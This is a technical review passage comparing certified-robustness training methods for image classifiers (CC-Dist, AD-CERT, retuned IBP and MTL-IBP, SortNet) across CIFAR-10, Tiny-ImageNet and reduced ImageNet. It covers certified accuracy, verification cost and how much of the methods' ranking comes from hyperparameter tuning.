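Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only on attacked images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty on the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's features, the inputs to the last layer. The student's features in this penalty are a mix of their values on the attacked image and their interval bounds. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a term that pushes the student's class probabilities on the attacked image towards the teacher's on the original image. A normal attack loss always falls as the margin grows, whereas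 the teacher's probabilities give a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 5% to another, the target margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9.

The verifier could certify few or none of the predictions of the teachers, which had no interval training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 88.23% of unaltered images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For the student, it certified 64.4% of the same images, with 81.55% clean accuracy. At 8/255, it certified none of the 500 for the teacher. The students therefore have ordinary layers, but their training is as specialized as SortNet's neurons.

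### Certified accuracy on four benchmarks

The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP and MTL-IBP, and the table shows their listed setting with the highest certified accuracy. The other figures come from the two distillation papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
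| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 | – |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 | – |
| CC-IBP | 79.51 / 63.50 | 54.46 / 35.42 | 41.28 / 26.53 | 25.94 / 13.69 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 28.17 / 13.96 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | – |

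On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, but it leads retuned MTL-IBP and CC-Dist by only about half a point. CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy. SortNet is eight points behind AD-CERT in certified accuracy and barely ahead of LipNeXt's converted ℓ2 result at 1.95/255, although LipNeXt benefited from generated images.

At 8/255 SortNet leads by 4.5 points, and its clean accuracy is close to the best. A better verifier could not reverse this order, because AD-CERT's network classifies only 36.69% of images correctly under AutoAttack, less than SortNet certifies. The teachers do better, at about 42%, but even a perfect verifier would put them less than two points ahead of SortNet in certified accuracy. They have a much larger lead in clean accuracy, where they reach 74% to 78%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.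 Interval training's slow progress there also suggests this, since plain IBP, from 2018, comes within half a point of AD-CERT after retuning.

Retuned MTL-IBP leads on Tiny-ImageNet by 2.5 points. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on that dataset, but they compared it with an earlier MTL-IBP result of 27.73%. On the reduced ImageNet, CC-Dist leads in both columns, and SortNet certifies about two thirds as many images as CC-Dist.

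Melis and colleagues describe SortNet as particularly strong on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and less competitive elsewhere, especially at small radii. Their table supports this description. SortNet scores 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 8.1 points lower at 2/255 and 10.0 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. It also scores 0.4 points lower on MNIST at 0.1 and 0.6 points lower at 0.3, by far the largest radius in the table, so a large radius alone is not enough to put SortNet ahead. Changing the radius changes which method is ahead only on CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in image size and number of classes as well as in radius.

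### Verification time and network size

Almost all the ReLU results come from one architecture, CNN7, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The layer sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list imply about 17 million weights and 230,000 ReLUs for CIFAR-10. CNN7 therefore has about 25 times as many ReLUs as CNN-A-Adv, the adversarially trained network on which the best ℓ2 verifier averaged 49 seconds per image. Verification is possible at this size mainly because the network was trained to be easier to verify.

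Melis and colleagues first try an attack, then increasingly accurate bounds, and finally branch and bound with α,β-CROWN. They allow 400 seconds for the last step and 1,000 seconds per image in total. Kaulen and colleagues also allow 1,000 seconds. The table compares the two. AD-CERT's averages are over all 10,000 images.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, training | AD-CERT, certification | AD-CERT, per image | MTL-IBP, per image |
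|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 h | 72.5 h | 26 s | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 h | 9.9 h | 3.6 s | 12 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 h | 42.8 h | 15 s | 37 s |

AD-CERT ran on part of an A100 GPU and MTL-IBP on an H100, so the last two columns also reflect the difference in hardware. De Palma used a different verifier, OVAL, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Certification took less than 8 hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 12 days for the 50,000 images of the reduced ImageNet.

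Verification takes longer at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius because training relies less on intervals there. Both distillation papers set α to 0.5 at 8/255 but to 0.01 at 2/255, which leaves far more work for branch and bound. For the original MTL-IBP networks at 8/255, the fast CROWN bounds certified 34.64%, and complete verification raised this only to 35.44%. At 2/255, complete verification raised certified accuracy from 51.35%, which is below SortNet's, to 63.24%.

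SortNet needs one forward pass per image at any radius. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify individual inputs in real time.

### How much of the ranking is tuning

Every interval-based method has many settings, including α, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack and the radius used in training. Researchers have mostly tuned these by hand, but Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 automated tuning trials for each method on each benchmark in their comparison across the whole trade-off.

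Retuning brought some older methods closer to the newer ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds, improved from 71.52% to 76.78% in clean accuracy and from 53.97% to 59.86% in certified accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.00%, slightly more than AD-CERT's 93.98%. Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above 0.5 points as significant, because repeated runs varied by up to that much. By this standard, the top three methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are tied in certified accuracy.

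Melis and colleagues trained De Palma's distillation method, CC-Dist, in their own software, with a different teacher and mostly the settings they had chosen for their own distillation method, AD-CERT. Its certified accuracy was 59.80% instead of 64.60% at 2/255, and 23.57% instead of 27.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. De Palma's own results were much more stable, averaging 64.43% over six runs at 2/255. At 8/255 the average was 35.05%, about half a point below the single run in the comparison table.

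More seriously, researchers commonly choose the settings on the same images they use for the final evaluation. De Palma did so, in line with earlier work, and so did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments, to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning at 2/255 on a separate fifth of the training images, the trade-offs were worse for all four methods. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but they conclude that published results substantially overestimate how well these methods work on new images.

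Long time limits matter less for comparing methods. Cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the best settings on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced the total time from 1,311 hours to 208, a factor of about six, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold.

The comparison uses SortNet's 2022 figures without retuning it, while the ReLU networks had four more years of development. This makes SortNet's lead at 8/255 more impressive and its deficits elsewhere harder to interpret. De Palma notes that generated images improve SortNet's result at 8/255 further, and suggests that Lipschitz networks might also benefit from a teacher.
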